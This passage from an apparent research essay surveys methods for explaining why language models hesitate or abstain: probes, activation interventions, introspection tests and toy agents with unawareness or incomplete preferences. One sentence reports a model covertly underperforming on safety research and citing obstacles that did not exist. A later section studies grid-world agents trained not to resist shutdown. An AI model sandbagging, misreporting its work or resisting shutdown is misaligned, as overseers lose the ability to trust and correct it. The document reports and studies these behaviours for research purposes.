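The measure of missing knowledge didn't work at all here, even though trivia mostly tests knowledge. The five copies share almost all their knowledge, so if the original model never learned a fact, all five may give the same wrong answer.

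The measure of vagueness may partly reflect missing knowledge. One of Taparia and colleagues' example questions is which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a particular day in 1993. The question has only one sensible reading, but rewording it changed the answer enough to produce a high score for vague input. A model that only half remembers the musical could easily change its answer in this way. Conversely, a vague question may stay just as vague when reworded, and a model that always settles on the same reading will seem certain.

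Researchers could test this more directly by supplying what is missing. They could add the year to "Who was the president?" in one run and a page of relevant facts in another, and see which addition leads the model to settle on an answer.

All three measures use only the model's answers. *Trick or Neat* (2025) instead looked for vagueness in models' activations, using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a property from those activations. It reports that probes could tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones with at least 90% accuracy, although most of the models had trouble identifying ambiguity when asked. But the study found no single direction in the activations that represented ambiguity. The activations for ambiguous and clear versions of the same sentence often lay close together, so vagueness may have no simple counterpart to the pattern for unknown names.

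### Predicting a refusal without explaining it

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 errands in which an agent is asked to buy a laptop, and the probe predicts with 95% accuracy whether the agent will ask a question instead of buying. The probe may be detecting why the agent hesitates, or it may be detecting the agent's plan to ask, which could look the same whether the laptops are nearly tied or some results failed to load. It may also be detecting the word "failed", if the agent tends to ask questions when a page contains it.

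Probes can find information that a model doesn't use for its task, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes in a review of earlier criticism. A model might represent two laptops as nearly tied but ask its question out of habit, without using that information.

The researcher can rule out some of these explanations by training the probe only on errands that end in the same question, to predict which version of the errand led to it. The probe should then be tested on new errands, such as booking a train, that share none of the original wording. The training cases must also put the model in the state the researcher intends. Two laptops that the researcher considers nearly tied may not be nearly tied for the model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can't learn to recognise uncertainty from questions that are easy for the model, and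 that a probe trained on artificial uncertainty will fail if real uncertainty looks different inside the model.

A probe should also outperform simpler evidence. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with a ranking score of 0.887, without any probe. Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may therefore be visible in the probabilities it gives to possible answers, even when the answer it prints is wrong.

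An intervention tests whether a pattern affects behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5% of questions when a low-confidence pattern was added, but on only 7.0% when a high-confidence pattern was added. This doesn't show why the model abstains when nobody interferes. The researchers built the patterns by comparing cases where the model was far more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with cases where it wasn't. The patterns could therefore partly encode the choice between answering and abstaining, whatever the reason for that choice.

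The recruiter could do something similar to Mara by telling her the offer expires tonight. She would have to choose, but the recruiter still would not know why she had wanted a week. Emotion steering likewise changed models' urn choices without showing the reasons behind the original ones.

Researchers could learn more from selective interventions. If they block the pattern for unknown names, a model should stop declining questions about a novel that doesn't exist but still ask which *Casino Royale* the user means. If they block a pattern for vagueness instead, the model should stop asking which *Casino Royale* but still decline questions about the nonexistent novel. If either change affected both kinds of question equally, the researchers would have found something the two share, such as a general tendency to hold back. The second test may be difficult because nobody seems to have found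 a single pattern for vagueness.

### Does a model report its own state?

Asking the model why it hesitates would be easier than examining its internals, but the answer is useful only if it depends on the model's internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and would change if the state it describes changed. The state must also influence the report through the model's internal processing, which rules out a model that notices something odd by reading its own earlier text. The report must also draw on a representation of the state, so a direct translation of the state into words does not count.

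Researchers can test the second condition by altering a model's activations while leaving the visible text alone. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight models answered questions about such changes, including in cases where nothing had changed. For only two models did stated confidence in a report predict better than chance whether the report was right. One was Qwen2.5-7B. Its answers about whether anything had changed carried no information, but its confidence in them predicted whether they were right with a score of 0.647, where chance is 0.5. A model's stated confidence may therefore be worth recording even when its report is uninformative.

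A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes predicted whether answers were right with scores of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the model's stated confidence was near chance. The paper attributes this gap to the model failing to express its internal signal in words.

Stated confidence also has some influence of its own on whether a model answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separated the activations linked to Gemma 4's stated confidence from those linked to the probabilities of its answers. Pushing only the first set towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. According to the paper, a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

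A report of low confidence therefore helps predict deferral but, as with people, is much less useful for explaining it. Asking for reasons could reveal more, but a stated obstacle may not be the real reason. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a November 2026 report in which OpenAI found its model citing obstacles that didn't exist.

### Agents with a known cause

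These methods are all hard to check on a language model, because nobody knows why it hesitates. Researchers could first try them on simple agents they have built to hesitate for a particular reason.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) describes an agent that knows it may be unaware of some of the actions it could take. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each move has a probability and a reward. The agent begins aware of only some of the actions, plus a special one called "explore", which leaves it in the same state but may reveal a new action.

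The chance of a discovery is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions left to find and t is the number of the current attempt. The chance can rise with t, as when you feel for the power button on a new phone and each failure leaves fewer places to look. It can also fall, for example when you are looking for a proof, because each failure makes it more likely that there isn't one.

If D falls too fast, the agent may never find what it needs. Suppose one action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that it is still missing after t attempts is

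(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that the agent still hasn't found the missing action is 75% after one attempt and 67% after two, and it never drops below 50%. If the known action gives a reward of 1 and the missing one gives 2, no strategy has an expected reward above 1.5 in the long run, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what its reward is. More generally, Halpern, Rong and Saxena show that when D(1, t) is always below one, the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible if the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts is infinite, but there are problems where it can't if the sum is finite.

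Their algorithm also specifies when to give up. With N states and an acceptable failure rate of δ, the agent explores a state until the values of D(1, t) add up to at least ln(4N/δ). With one state, a δ of 5% and a D(1, t) of 10% on every attempt, this takes 44 attempts. If those attempts reveal nothing, the agent stops exploring that state and uses what it already knows.

To check Piermont's test, an experimenter could pair this agent with one that has every action but hasn't learned how much reward each one gives. Both give up reward now to learn, so their delays may look alike. The second agent should accept a plan such as "use whichever of my actions turns out to give the most reward". The first should refuse it, as long as it expects a discovery worth the wait. A third agent, which already has every action but doesn't know it has them all, should refuse too. If the test couldn't sort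 agents like these, the recruiter would have no reason to trust its result for Mara.

These agents are a more limited check on internal measurements. The experimenter gives the first agent an "explore" button and the odds of a discovery, so a probe would find a signal for exploring that the experimenter had put there. A language model may have no such button. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes a later agent that is somewhat closer to a chatbot because it discovers things it hadn't foreseen by taking an expert's advice instead of exploring at random.

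Other researchers have built agents meant to lack preferences between some outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this as a way to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can delay their own shutdown by moving onto a button. Each agent is meant to have preferences only between games of the same length. It should collect as many coins as it can, whatever a game's length, but show no tendency to make games longer or shorter.

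The sweetening test should work on such an agent. If a short game and a long game each offer two coins, the agent should choose each about equally often, and it should still do so if the long game offers a third coin. An agent that was indifferent between the lengths would always choose the long game once it offered the third coin.

The same agent could also help to test probes. It should be indifferent between two routes that take equally long and yield equally many coins, but its preferences between games of different lengths should be incomplete. Researchers could therefore compare indifference and incomplete preferences inside one network, where both lead to random choices. If a probe could tell them apart in new grid worlds, before researchers added any extra coin, the activations would contain information that the choices didn't.

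However, these agents may not have the intended gap in their preferences. In training, an agent gets less reward for coins if it keeps choosing games of the same length, which encourages it to vary the length. But the reward still assigns a number to every possible result of a whole series of games, so the agent may have learned a complete ranking in which variety comes first. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown, but an agent could behave as they want without having incomplete preferences in the economists' sense.

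### A signal for something missing

The pattern for unknown names depends on the prompt containing a name. The model tries to look up "Wilson Brown" and fails. If an option never appears in the prompt and the model has no concept of it, the model has nothing to look up, so a probe may have nothing to find. A naively unaware model could therefore have the same activations as one that has been given a complete list of options.

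Introspective unawareness is more promising, because an agent's suspicion that it is missing options could leave a trace in the model even if the options themselves can't. Researchers could look for a pattern that appears when some search results fail to load, when a list breaks off halfway and when a contract has a page missing. The pattern should not appear when a list is complete but the odds are unknown, or when two options are nearly tied. If adding it made an agent search for more laptops, and blocking it made the agent settle for the ones on the page, it would be a good candidate for a suspicion of missing options. But all of these prompts contain a visible hint that something is missing, so a harder test is whether the pattern ever appears without one.

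To tell whether a model hesitates because it is unaware of an option, researchers need to know what its training left out. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises earlier work on what models know for rarely checking what the models saw in training. Researchers could create the gap themselves by training two small models on the same text, with every mention of refurbished laptops removed from one model's copy. They could then ask both models to buy a laptop on a budget too small for a new one.

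If the second model answered that nothing is affordable and showed no sign of the suspicion pattern, it would seem to be naively unaware, and only comparing it with the first model would reveal what it lacked. If the pattern did appear, the researchers would have evidence of a suspicion that no prompt had introduced. They would still have to make sure that the model lacked the concept, because a model that has read about used laptops and about repairs may be able to infer it.
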